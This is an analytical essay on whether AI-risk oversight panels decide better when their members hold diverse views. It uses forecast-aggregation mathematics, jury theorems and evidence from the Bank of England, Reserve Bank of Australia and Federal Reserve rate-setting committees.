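# Does diversity of views on AI risk make oversight bodies decide better?

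## What diversity of views means and how it could improve a decision

Governments and companies have set up panels, institutes and boards to judge how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is and what to do about it. The experts qualified to sit on them disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Whoever appoints such a body has to choose, knowingly or not, between members who see the danger differently and members who largely agree. Which kind of body makes better decisions?

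The European Union has a scientific panel of sixty experts under its AI Act, its main law on AI. The panel first met in person at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. A separate group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. National institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test new models for dangerous abilities. AI companies also have their own safety boards, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Some of these oversight bodies only advise or warn, while others can delay an action.

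Appointing members with varied views does not ensure that those views affect the decision. Members with unusual views may keep quiet about them. If they do speak, the body still needs a way to combine many judgments into one, such as an average, a majority vote or a text that everyone will sign. A panel can look diverse when it is appointed and lose all of that diversity later, so a list of members is poor evidence of how a body handles disagreement.

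### Beliefs, preferences and backgrounds

Two panel members might vote differently on whether to restrict a new AI model because one thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the other does, which is belief diversity. Or they might agree on the probability but differ over which mistake they would rather make, restricting a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one, which is preference diversity. *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Jérôme Vandenbussche, 2006) makes the same distinction for committees that set interest rates, whose members can disagree about the state of the economy and how it works, and also about how much inflation to accept for the sake of output.

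Differences in belief may provide information, because members may have noticed different things about the world. No future event will prove one member's dread of false alarms correct, so an average of preferences has no true value to approach. A mix of preferences is more like insurance, as Philipp Maier calls it in *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, because a committee keeps policy from following one person's strong leanings.

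Preference diversity can also impair the exchange of beliefs. Members who want the same thing have good reason to share what they know. In the ideal case, according to Vandenbussche, a committee of N people is equivalent to one person who has seen N pieces of evidence. If their aims differ enough, a member may gain by slanting the evidence, and colleagues who suspect this will discount what they hear. Repeated dealings and concern for reputation limit this problem to some degree.

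Background diversity means differences in nationality, gender, discipline or employer. An appointing authority can see these on a CV, but it can't see beliefs there. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, separates identity diversity from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people categorise and predict. Identity diversity may bring cognitive diversity but doesn't guarantee it. Two computer scientists from different continents who trained on the same textbooks may give the same estimate of AI risk, while two who work on the same corridor may give very different ones. A body may still have good reasons other than accuracy to want varied backgrounds, such as legitimacy.

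### Judging a body before the event

Comparing how well oversight bodies decide requires a measure of decision quality. One could count how often each body is right, or check its calibration, for example whether about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance happen. One could also look at how each body trades off false alarms against missed dangers.

It is hard to judge how well a panel forecasts AI catastrophe when none has happened. A panel that had never warned of anything would so far have a perfect record. Checking calibration requires many comparable events, and a catastrophe may happen once or never. Scoring a single forecast does not help much either. If one member says 1%, another says 10% and nothing happens, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, and few people would accept that difference as proof of who forecast better. Worse, a successful warning can look just like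 a false alarm. If a government blocks a model on a panel's advice and no disaster follows, nobody finds out whether the model was dangerous.

The most direct substitute researchers use is to score people on short-run questions that do get answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI systems that make forecasts, using 113 yes-or-no questions that were settled between May and July 2025, such as whether the chat company Discord would announce plans to go public. It used a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating an honest probability. However, skill at three-month questions may not carry over to rare events decades away.

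Laboratory experiments are a second substitute because the experimenter knows the right answer to the task. A third is to infer accuracy from votes. In *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014) estimated how often members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee voted correctly, even though nobody observes the correct interest rate. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the model of voting used to produce it.

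### What averaging does to error

Suppose each member of a body states a probability for some event, and the body adopts the average. Score the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and measure error as the squared distance between estimate and outcome. Then the following always holds:

*squared error of the group average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates*

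Aitchison and colleagues credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. Page calls a shorter version, "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity", the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

If three members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 65%, their average is 30%. Their estimates differ from that average by 25, 10 and 35 percentage points, so the variance is (0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.1225)/3, or 0.065.

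| Estimate | Squared error if the event occurs | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Average of the members' errors | 0.555 | 0.155 |
| Error of the group's 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The group beats its average member by 0.065 in both columns. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the short proof. Each member's error is the group's error plus that member's distance from the group average. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the group's squared error plus the variance, because distances from an average sum to zero and the cross term drops out. Rearranging gives the identity. In this exact form it holds only for squared error, but *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), by Wood and colleagues, extends it to other measures, including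 the logarithmic scores common in forecasting.

The identity guarantees only that the average does better in expectation than deferring to a member picked at random, as *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) puts it. Deferring to the best member would do better still, if someone could identify that member in advance. In the example, the member at 65% beats the group if the catastrophe occurs, and the other two beat it if it does not. The group may also be inaccurate. *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd* (Allen and Webber, 2025) used a game to collect predictions of the final rankings of English Premier League football clubs over two seasons, and compared them with predictions from pundits, football blogs and betting odds. The results cast doubt on the idea that crowds are wise, which is consistent with the identity because a crowd can beat its average member and still be badly wrong.

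The identity also doesn't show that adding a dissenter always helps. If a fourth member joins with an estimate of 95%, the variance nearly doubles, from 0.065 to 0.128, and the average estimate rises to about 46%. If no catastrophe occurs, the members' average error then rises from 0.155 to 0.342, and the group's own error more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.214. An extreme member raises both the variance and the average error, and the group's error falls only if the variance rises by more than the average error. *LoMETab* (2026), a machine-learning paper, spells out this condition for ensembles of models.

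If the catastrophe had occurred, the same newcomer would have cut the group's error from 0.49 to 0.289. The newcomer lowers the group's expected error if the true probability is above about 38%, which is halfway between the old average and the new one, and raises it if the true probability is below that. A dissenter helps by pulling the average towards the truth, but the distance between someone's estimate and their colleagues' is not evidence of whether the true probability is higher or lower than the average.

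Track records can show which dissenters improve a group's forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five AI models. The best combination used four of the models. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its predictions were less closely correlated with the others'.

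Diversity clearly helped here, but the conditions were favourable. The five models scored within a few points of each other, so the team gave up almost no accuracy to get variety. The test also covered only one tournament, and the researchers are more confident in the ranking than in the exact sizes. An AI risk panel considering appointing someone with an unusual estimate rarely has a comparable record to consult.

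*The Error of Crowds* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) raises a different objection, to the choice of squared error itself. Yudkowsky points out that averaging lowers error only because squared error is convex, meaning that the penalty grows faster than the mistake, so one large miss is penalised more than two half-sized ones. If the penalty flattened out instead, averaging could increase it, yet nobody would conclude that people should stop listening to each other. On this view, arguing is a different process from averaging, which seems right. If one member has seen a test result that settles the matter, the others should adopt that member's estimate outright rather than move a third of the way towards it.

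### Majorities and shared mistakes

Many bodies decide by voting, and the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic theorem about voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every member has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. Suppose also that the members are independent, so that learning that one is right gives no clue about whether another is. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 73% in a group of nine. If each member is right only 40% of the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right, and in a group of nine it is right about 27% of the time.

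The independence condition is the weak point, because votes can move together even when ballots are secret and members are kept apart. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this happens when votes have common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts or training. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Adding members then brings the group's decision closer to what the shared evidence supports, but can't make up for evidence that is misleading. If every member of an AI panel relies on one company's test results, and the tests missed a dangerous ability, a panel of sixty will miss it just as one person would.

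In the theory of voting, the more members differ in their sources and ways of reasoning, the less their votes correlate, and the more often one member's mistake is offset by another's correct answer. *Jury Theorems* distinguishes this diversity from differences in competence. In the favorable case, members are equally reliable for different reasons. But adding people who are less reliable than the existing members can lower the majority's chance of being right, even as the group grows.

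For numerical estimates the cost of correlated errors has an exact form. Let each member's error have variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average of n members is then

*s²(r + (1 − r)/n)*

If the errors of a committee's nine members barely correlate, at r = 0.1, the error variance of their average is (0.1 + 0.9/9) s², or 0.20 s². For a panel of sixty at r = 0.5, it is (0.5 + 0.5/60) s², or about 0.51 s². The small committee's average therefore has well under half the error variance of the large panel's, assuming that the individual members are equally good. Appointing more members would barely reduce the large panel's error variance, because only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. At r = 0.5, even a panel of a thousand would have an error variance just above 0.50 s².

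Clemen and Winkler expressed the same algebra as an equivalent number of independent experts, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). By this formula, the committee of nine is equivalent to five independent people and the panel of sixty to about two. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they warned that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) found that nine leading AI models from seven model families, judging the same items, supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

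The values 0.1 and 0.5 are illustrations, and nobody has measured r for an AI risk panel. Human experts in other fields tend to agree closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled the reasons and found that the most important factor was how strongly the pieces of information available to the experts correlate with each other. In the earlier studies they collected, correlations between experts' judgments averaged 0.60 among staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and reached 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula, however, uses correlations between errors. Good experts agree partly because their judgments are all close to the truth, so these figures probably overstate how strongly their errors correlate.

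Shared bias matters as well as correlation, and the formula above leaves it out. If every member leans 10 percentage points too high, for example, the average is also 10 points too high. Page writes the full expected error with a separate term for squared bias. Averaging the estimates of like-minded members does not remove this bias, and only members who lean the other way can offset it.

When members share their sources in discussion, each gains a broader basis for judgment, which *Jury Theorems* counts as a main benefit of having a diverse group. But discussion also makes members more alike, so while each member's error variance (s²) falls, the correlation between their errors (r) rises. If discussion raises r from 0.1 to 0.5 in the committee of nine, the committee's average improves only if s² falls to less than 36% of what it was. A good exchange of evidence might well reduce it that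 much, but polite convergence on the chair's opinion would not.

### From a probability to a vote

An oversight body usually has to use its estimate to decide whether to act, for example by issuing a warning or recommending a halt, so its members' preferences matter again. The model that Hansen and colleagues applied to interest rates carries over directly. Suppose a member gives a missed danger a weight of θ (theta) and a false alarm a weight of 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and let p be the member's probability that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pθ, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − θ). Acting is therefore at least as good as doing nothing whenever p is at least 1 − θ, which is the member's action threshold.

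Suppose one member puts the danger at only 2% but regards a missed catastrophe as 99 times worse than a false alarm, so that θ = 0.99. This member's threshold is 1%, so they vote to act. A colleague puts the danger at 20% but has θ = 0.7, which gives a threshold of 30%, so they vote against. Someone who saw only the votes would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first member thought the danger more likely.

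A single vote does not reveal what a member believes, and a long voting record may not either. Hansen and colleagues note that, in their framework, a lasting difference in prior beliefs cannot be distinguished from a difference in preferences (θ), because either one tilts a member towards the same side at every meeting. An authority that balances a panel by appointing some people known for backing restrictions and some known for opposing them may therefore get a range of preferences when it wanted a range of beliefs. It could find out by asking candidates how likely they think a harm is and, separately, how likely it would have to be for them to act.

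The weights also affect how outsiders grade a body. Suppose one panel misses one danger and raises no false alarms, while another misses nothing and raises twenty false alarms. At θ = 0.99, the first panel's weighted error is 0.99 and the second's is 0.20, so the second did better. At θ = 0.7, the totals are 0.7 and 6, so the first did better. Two fair-minded assessors who use different weights could therefore look at the same histories and disagree about which panel decided better.

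Even if its members share a threshold, a body has to decide how to combine their judgments. For example, the three members with estimates of 5%, 20% and 65% might all have a threshold of 25%. If the body averages their estimates, it gets 30% and acts. If it takes a vote, it does nothing, because two of the three are below the threshold. Unlike averaging, voting ignores how far the third member's estimate is from the others. This loses useful information if the third member knows something the others have missed, but it protects the body if the 65% estimate has little evidence behind it.

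## The Bank of England's mix of insiders and outsiders

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which has set Britain's interest rates since June 1997, deliberately mixes insiders and outsiders. Five of its nine members, including the governor, are internal, meaning they hold senior posts at the Bank. The other four are external members, whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister) appoints from outside. Their terms last three years, and the Chancellor can renew them. The Bank says it has external members to gain thinking and expertise beyond its own.

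All nine members see the same staff briefings and share a goal of 2% inflation. After they discuss the economy, the governor proposes a rate that he or she expects a majority to accept. Each member has one vote, and anyone who disagrees names a different rate. The Bank publishes the votes by name. Hansen and colleagues studied 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009 and found at least one dissent in 64% of them. Splits of 5–4 and 6–3 were fairly common.

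### Inferring accuracy from votes

Hansen and colleagues had to infer the members' accuracy and leanings from these votes. Their model treats each meeting as a choice between a higher rate and a lower one, which fits the record well because members split three ways at only seven meetings. In the model, members start with a shared probability, q, based on public information, that the higher rate is right. The researchers estimated q mainly from a Reuters survey that asked 30 to 50 market economists before each meeting what the committee would do.

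Each member then forms a private assessment. In the model, this equals the truth (1 if the higher rate is right, 0 if the lower one is) plus a random error with standard deviation σ (sigma). Members with a smaller σ are more precise. Members vote for the higher rate if q and their private assessment together put them above their action threshold, which depends on θ, here the weight they give to wrongly choosing the lower rate.

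A hawk, who especially dislikes inflation and so has a high θ, votes for the higher rate more often than colleagues do, whether or not it is right. A more precise member votes for it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The data do not include which rate was right, but the nine votes at a meeting, combined with q, make one answer more likely than the other. If the survey pointed to a rise and eight members voted for one, a rise was probably right and the ninth vote was probably a mistake. The researchers looked for the values of θ and precision that best explained the whole voting record. They estimated these for internals and externals as groups because most individuals had cast too few votes.

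By these estimates, internal members were more precise than external members (σ of 0.39 against 0.54) and more hawkish (θ of 0.65 against 0.34). The gap in θ almost disappears if the model assumes that members vote strategically, considering only the cases in which their own vote would decide the outcome. The simpler assumption, that members vote for the rate they think best, predicted votes slightly better. The estimates of precision are the same under both assumptions.

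The team then used these estimates to simulate committees of different sizes. In the most uncertain meetings, when q is 0.5, a single internal picks the right rate about 90% of the time. A committee of five internals does so 7 to 11 percentage points more often, and four more internals add another 1 to 3 points. The gains shrink because, by Condorcet's arithmetic, if five independent people are each right 90% of the time, their majority is already right 99% of the time. A committee of nine externals is right in 95% of these meetings. A committee of unbiased non-experts would need about 30 members to match the five internals.

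Externals might still improve the committee's decisions by offsetting the internals' hawkishness. In the simulations, this helps at some meetings and hurts at others, and the effects roughly cancel on average. When q is 0.75, internals are too ready to accept the higher rate, and a large committee of externals does as well as a large committee of internals, even though externals are less precise. When q is 0.25, externals are too reluctant to abandon the lower rate, and internals outperform them by more than usual. Hansen and colleagues conclude that a fairly small committee of well-informed insiders performs very well, even with a hawkish bias.

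That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that members' private errors are independent, which rules out correlated errors beyond those in the shared starting point, q. Yet correlated errors are the main reason to worry about a committee of insiders. Suppose a flaw in the staff's forecast misled every internal at one meeting in twenty. A committee of internals, however large, could then be right at most 95% of the time. Externals read the same forecast, so the flaw might mislead them too, but the simulations can't show whether it would. The simulations also compare only all-internal and all-external committees, not the mixture the Bank has. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how one member's arguments change another's mind.

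### The opposite answer from the same votes

*What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, studied the same committee over the same period and found that externals were better informed. It put σ at 1.03 for externals and 1.72 for internals. Only the order of these values can be compared with the 2014 results, because the two studies use different scales. The 2014 paper does not cite the earlier finding, but differences in method explain much of the conflict.

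The 2010 study measures members' private information by how far they depart from conventional wisdom. A member with no private information can only follow conventional wisdom, so one who often votes against it, sometimes for a higher rate and sometimes for a lower one, must have private information or believe they do. When conventional wisdom gives the higher rate a 75% chance of being right, the estimates imply that an internal member votes for it 98% of the time and an external member 75% of the time. Hansen and McMahon measured conventional wisdom by adjusting the Reuters survey using the committee's own votes, so the measure rises with the share of members who voted for the higher rate.

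Suppose the market economists and eight members favor no change, and one external votes for a cut. In the 2010 study, the eight votes help define the conventional wisdom, and the dissent is a sign of private knowledge. In the 2014 study, the eight votes are evidence of the right answer, and the dissent is probably an error. Because externals dissent more often, they look well informed by the first method and imprecise by the second.

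Both studies' methods can make members look better informed than they are. In the 2010 study, a member who voted at random would look well informed. In the 2014 study, five internals who voted together out of loyalty would look much like five who had each reached the right answer alone. *Decade of Dissent* (Harris and Spencer, 2008) cites earlier work showing that internals are significantly more prone than externals to vote as a bloc, and suggests that people may hold back from opposing colleagues who work for the same organization. Neither study compares the votes with later inflation, which would have been a more direct test.

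Hansen and McMahon's interpretation is that externals know different things, not that they know more in any absolute sense. Market economists may think like the Bank's insiders, because many of them once worked in central banking or because the Bank's forecasts shape opinion in the market. The votes do not seem to support a stronger interpretation. Externals disagreed with the prevailing view more often, but how often they were right to do so is unknown.

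### Dissent as a bid for a second term

The externals may have known less than they appeared to. If a Chancellor prefers to reappoint members who seem expert, and experts depart from conventional wisdom, an external who wants a second term has a reason to depart from it more often than the evidence warrants.

Hansen and McMahon tested this using a change in externals' prospects for reappointment. In January 2000 Willem Buiter, one of the first externals, published a letter urging the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, to limit externals to a single term. Brown reappointed none of the original group, but by February 2003 he had reappointed Stephen Nickell, and second terms looked possible again. In between, new externals had less to gain from impressing anyone. The estimated σ for externals in their first year was 2.70 in that period and 0.88 at other times, so their private signals appeared over three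 times noisier when they had little hope of a second term. Internals showed no such change. This suggests that new externals at other times exaggerated their expertise to keep their seats.

The evidence is thin. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the 5% level with another measure of conventional wisdom. By the membership dates in the paper, only five externals spent any part of their first year in that period, so the personalities of a few people could explain the result. A comparison of academics with other externals is consistent with the result. σ stayed at about 1 for academics, who had research careers to return to, but for the others it rose from 1.18 in the first year to 1.75 later, as if they had stopped trying to stand out.

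The hope of a second term may also have discouraged externals from taking extreme positions. They began with neutral leanings, drifted towards lower rates after their first year, and drifted further when reappointment was unlikely. Hansen and McMahon call reappointment a double-edged sword because it may also tempt members to exaggerate what they know. They suggest that the government could consider a one-term limit or appoint more academics. For an AI panel, the appointment rule deserves as much thought as the choice of members, since a renewable term can produce disagreement that carries no information.

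### What a steady lean reveals

Hansen and colleagues stress that we cannot use votes to separate prior beliefs from preferences, so the estimates of θ are ambiguous in a way that matters even more for AI. A "hawk" may hate inflation, or may use an economic model that tends to predict more of it. Hansen and McMahon avoid the problem by calling θ a member's "philosophy", which covers both.

The two kinds of member would respond differently to evidence on an AI panel. Suppose one member puts the chance of catastrophe from a model at 20% and would restrict it at 10% or more. Another puts the chance at 2% but would restrict it at 0.1% or more. Both repeatedly vote for restriction. Then a convincing safety test cuts both estimates tenfold, to 2% and 0.2%. Only the first member now opposes restriction, which an observer could not have predicted from their earlier votes. The Bank's committee has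 an agreed inflation target, which limits how far members' preferences can diverge. AI panels generally have no agreed level of acceptable risk, so their votes should be even harder to interpret.

The externals' lean towards looser policy also came more from particular individuals than from externals as a group. Harris and Spencer counted dissents over the committee's first ten years. Externals dissented in just over one in five of their votes, and internals in just under one in ten. Three-quarters of the externals' dissents, 73 votes, were for looser policy, meaning lower interest rates, but four people cast 51 of them. Six of the fourteen externals dissented more often for tighter policy than for looser. How long members had worked in universities, banking, government or industry made a negligible difference to how they dissented. Hansen and colleagues found no significant differences in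 preferences or precision by age, by doctorate, or between academics and people from the private sector. Choosing members with more varied backgrounds would apparently have done little to make the votes more varied.

The committee's most famous dissenter is David Blanchflower, an external member from 2006 to 2009. Blanchflower and Levin (2023), in *Diverse Views in Monetary Policy*, recount that in 2008 he was the only committee member to warn of the coming crisis. The Bank's inflation report that August did not mention the risk of recession, although by their account Europe's recession had begun in April. By early October the major central banks were cutting rates together.

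Blanchflower was right about the largest shock the committee had yet faced, but his record also fits a steady preference for lower interest rates. By May 2007, when Harris and Spencer's count ends and well before the recession, he had already dissented in four of his first twelve votes, each time for looser policy. Someone who usually wants lower rates will be right whenever a recession comes. He gave the right reason in advance, which counts in his favor, but a single success isn't enough to distinguish foresight from that preference. Although the Chancellor had appointed someone willing to dissent, his dissents did little good at the time because he had only one of nine votes and the majority set the rate.

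### Disagreement that the votes leave out

Dissent later became rare. In a 2017 speech reported by the New Statesman, Kristin Forbes, an external member about to step down, said that about 10% of votes in the committee's first 16 years went against the majority, and that a third of these came from internals. (Harris and Spencer's count for the first ten years is higher, at 14.5%.) From 2014, 3% of votes were dissents, and no internal had dissented since 2013. Tony Yates, a former head of monetary policy strategy at the Bank, told the magazine that internals act like a block vote and should not have a majority. He also wanted to bar externals from later jobs at the Bank, because the hope of a well-paid post gives them a reason to agree with the people who might hire them. Hansen and McMahon found evidence of the opposite temptation, and the two may affect different people.

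Even when dissent was common, the votes may have hidden most of the disagreement. A column on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, found only one vote between late 1998 and the summer of 2007 that was more than a quarter of a percentage point from the majority's choice. By the committee's own estimate, raising rates by a full point for a year changes inflation by at most a little over 0.3 points. A quarter-point dissent therefore implies a disagreement of less than 0.1 points about inflation, while the Bank's published forecast range was about six points wide. Nine people who were so unsure about future inflation could hardly have agreed so closely about it, and their speeches show that they did not. The column concludes that members used their votes to show the direction of their disagreement but not its size. They may have wanted to protect confidence in the committee, protect their own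 reputations, or move rates gradually.

Infrequent dissent is also weak evidence that a committee is confident. Firrell and Reinold, two members of the Bank's staff, estimated members' views by counting phrases such as "higher inflation" and "unemployment falling" in their speeches. They compared these views with the votes in calm periods and in uncertain ones, when share prices were volatile or outside forecasters disagreed. Dissent was no more common in the uncertain periods. Each member's views changed more, but members did not differ more from one another, perhaps because none was better than the others at interpreting events. If an AI panel votes unanimously about a new kind of model, its members may all be equally unsure.

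### Signed reasons

When inflation rose far above target after the pandemic, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that their forecasts had deteriorated to a similar degree. He attributes these large, correlated errors mostly to global shocks such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and adds that any poor methods that contributed were common to central banks in general. Adding outsiders to a committee offers little protection against such errors if the outsiders come from the same profession.

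Bernanke also criticized the habit of building each forecast on the last one with small adjustments, which can make forecasters slow to recognize that the economy has changed. He recommended that the committee regularly examine alternative scenarios, including ones in which its key assumptions are wrong. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations. According to an account on Today in the Markets, he did not go as far as proposing forecasts based on the members' own expectations for interest rates, which might have shown how much the members disagreed.

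In November 2025 the Bank began publishing a signed paragraph from each member. Bailey (2025) presented this in *Opening Remarks* as part of the response to Bernanke's review. Reuters noted that the Bank had never set out members' individual views in this way. Earlier minutes recorded each member's vote but not who had made which argument.

The first set of paragraphs, in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), accompanied a 5–4 vote against a cut, with internal and external members on both sides. Catherine Mann voted with the majority because she believed inflation would probably persist. Clare Lombardelli, who voted the same way, also worried about persistent inflation but found the case for weak consumer spending compelling. She argued that the committee could easily cut later, whereas having to reverse a cut would damage its credibility, so her vote depended partly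 on which mistake would do more harm. Governor Andrew Bailey, much like the four members who wanted to cut, found the arguments for lower inflation more convincing than those for higher inflation, but he preferred to wait for more data. A vote tally would not show these differences among the three. An AI panel could publish similar paragraphs at little expense.

In later decisions, the paragraphs showed differences that the votes did not. In June 2026, when the committee held the rate at 3.75% by 7–2, Reuters quoted Bailey as content to hold while accepting that the risks to inflation were on the upside. In November 2026 the committee raised the rate to 4%. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that support for a rise had grown from three votes to eight since the previous decision. The ninth member voted for 4.25%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England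 raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). All nine therefore wanted higher rates, but Danske Bank's analyst note *Bank of England* (2026) found different views in their statements about where rates should go next.

Publishing members' signed reasons makes disagreement easier to see, but nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) record a largely positive reaction to the new format from people in financial markets, who want to predict the committee's decisions rather than judge their quality. A signed paragraph also gives a member who hopes for reappointment another chance to appear independent.

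Blanchflower and Levin want to go further. They argue that the governor has too much power because he or she chairs the committee, sets its agenda, and may influence the promotion of the internals who vote on it. Externals who work part-time and have limited access to staff analysis may have little influence. They propose that every member work full-time and serve a single non-renewable term, with terms staggered. Members would publish majority, concurring and dissenting opinions, as judges do. The ban on second terms fits the evidence on reappointment, though that evidence also suggests that externals might drift further from their colleagues without the hope of a second term. Blanchflower's own experience shaped these proposals, and no one has directly tested them as a package.

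Australia's experience suggests that outsiders do not necessarily challenge insiders, even when they hold a majority. Outsiders held six of the nine seats on the old board of the Reserve Bank of Australia. But in *The Governance of Monetary Policy*, a background report for an official review of the bank, Gai (2023) found that the internal members and the Treasury's representative held the balance of power. Governments had tended to fill the outside seats with prominent people who had little expertise in macroeconomics and little scope to challenge the insiders' proposals.

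In March 2025 a new Monetary Policy Board took over setting Australian interest rates, again with six outsiders among its nine members. It publishes how many members voted each way but, unlike the Bank of England, not how each member voted. Anonymity gives members less reason to dissent for show or to fear being the only dissenter. But researchers cannot track any one member's votes across meetings, so studies like the two on the Bank of England would be impossible.

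## The Federal Reserve and laboratory committees that imitate it

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, draws its members from across the country, but it has usually followed its chair far more closely than the Bank of England's committee follows the governor. It has twelve votes. Seven belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms for terms of up to fourteen years. The president of the New York Reserve Bank always has a vote, and the presidents of the other eleven regional Reserve Banks take turns with the remaining four. All twelve regional presidents join the discussion, whether or not they can vote that year.

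Each regional Reserve Bank's non-banker directors, rather than the White House, choose its president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. The Board also appoints half of those directors, so Washington has some influence over the choice from the start.

The chair has only one vote, and most of the chair's power comes from custom. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Board, called the committee under Alan Greenspan "autocratically collegial", meaning that Greenspan came close to dictating its decisions. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) cites an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the committee in the 1970s, weighed about as much as everyone else's combined.

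Custom also discourages dissent. Wrightson ICAP's *Value of Dissents* collects remarks by regional presidents, including Narayana Kocherlakota of Minneapolis, who said in 2011 that his bar for dissenting would be "pretty high". He described a member who points out a policy's drawbacks at the meeting and then votes for it anyway. Colleagues do not seem to have punished dissenters socially. Richard Fisher of Dallas recalled patting Jeffrey Lacker of Richmond on the back at lunch after a lost vote. Dissent may harm the Federal Reserve more than the dissenter, because the Fed's critics in Congress can quote the dissenter against it.

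### Lacker's account of the late response to inflation

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) first raised interest rates after the pandemic in March 2022, when US consumer prices were already rising by nearly 8% a year. Lacker (2024), in *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*, argues that a loss of diversity in policymakers' views may have contributed to the delay. The Fed's rate-setting committee held eleven consecutive scheduled meetings without a dissent, from November 2020 to January 2022, while economists outside the Fed disagreed widely about inflation. Few members voiced different views in speeches or interviews either.

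Dissent had already been falling. Lacker counts 1.03 dissents per meeting from 2010 to 2013, in Ben Bernanke's second term as chair, then 0.70 under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell. At Yellen's rate, eleven meetings would have produced about eight dissents. Governors dissented 63 times in the 1980s but only twice between 1995 and early 2024.

Lacker offers two explanations, which he calls conjectures. One concerns the rule for appointing Reserve Bank presidents. In the 2000s the Board usually waited until a Reserve Bank had chosen a candidate, and then approved or objected. More recently, it has discussed lists of prospects with the search committee early on and suggested names. Lacker suspects that it steered the Reserve Banks towards people who shared its views and would not contradict it in public. In 2009 just over half of the regional presidents had published several academic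 papers on monetary economics or macroeconomics. All but two of that group had left by late 2021, and no president appointed since 2011 had a similar record.

The other conjecture is that the norm on dissent changed. Bernanke encouraged members to explain their own views in public, but Lacker thinks the committee later began to behave more like a corporate board, which argues in private and presents a single public position. He quotes a 2016 speech in which Powell, then a governor, said that airing diverse views helps sustain public support but can make the consensus harder to see. Powell also advised observers to listen carefully to the chair, who had most of the leverage.

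Lacker dissented often as president of the Richmond Fed, and his main documented example of the Board's involvement is the search for his own successor. His observations may still be right, but he counts votes and not speeches, so his claim that public statements became more uniform rests on his impression. The comparison between chairs is also uneven, because Bernanke's second term included large, controversial bond purchases, which gave members more to disagree about.

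Other central banks provide a better test. If the Fed's appointments and customs caused its delay, committees with different rules should have raised rates sooner. The Bank of England, which publishes each member's vote, first raised rates in December 2021, only three months before the Fed. Two of its members had voted for a rise in November and lost 7–2. The European Central Bank, which seeks consensus and publishes no votes, waited until July 2022. New Zealand's committee also seeks consensus, yet it raised rates in October 2021, before the other three. Open dissent did not consistently go with faster action, but these economies faced different shocks, and four cases are too few to settle the question. Bernanke's comparison of seven central banks also suggests that their delays had a common cause.

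When no one dissents, the members may simply agree. Several times a year, each participant in the Fed's policy meetings submits a forecast, which the Fed publishes without names, so participants have little reason to hide an unusual view. In March 2021, the highest of the eighteen forecasts for that year's inflation was 2.6%, on the measure the Fed targets, but actual inflation was above 5%. Members who expected such low inflation had no reason to vote to raise interest rates, and a stronger custom of dissent would hardly have helped.

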